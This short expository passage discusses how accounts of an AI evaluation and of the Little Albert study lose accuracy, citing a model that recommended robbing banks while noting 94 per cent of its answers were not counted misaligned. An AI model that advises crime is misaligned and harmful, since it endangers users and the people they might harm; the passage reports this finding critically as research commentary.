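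Retellings of the AI experiment already contain small errors. Schreiber and Goldstein write in their introduction that the original evaluation used only eight questions per model, but later in the same paper they give the result for the other 48. People also repeat striking examples more readily than rates. Macmillan's *Little Albert with Watson, Rayner, and furry animals*, a textbook caption, says Albert cried at "other furry objects" after his conditioning but does not mention that he played with the observers' hair. An account of a model that recommends robbing banks can mislead in the same way if it leaves out the 94 per cent of answers that did not count as misaligned. Nadaf avoids this by stating which set of questions each rate comes from.
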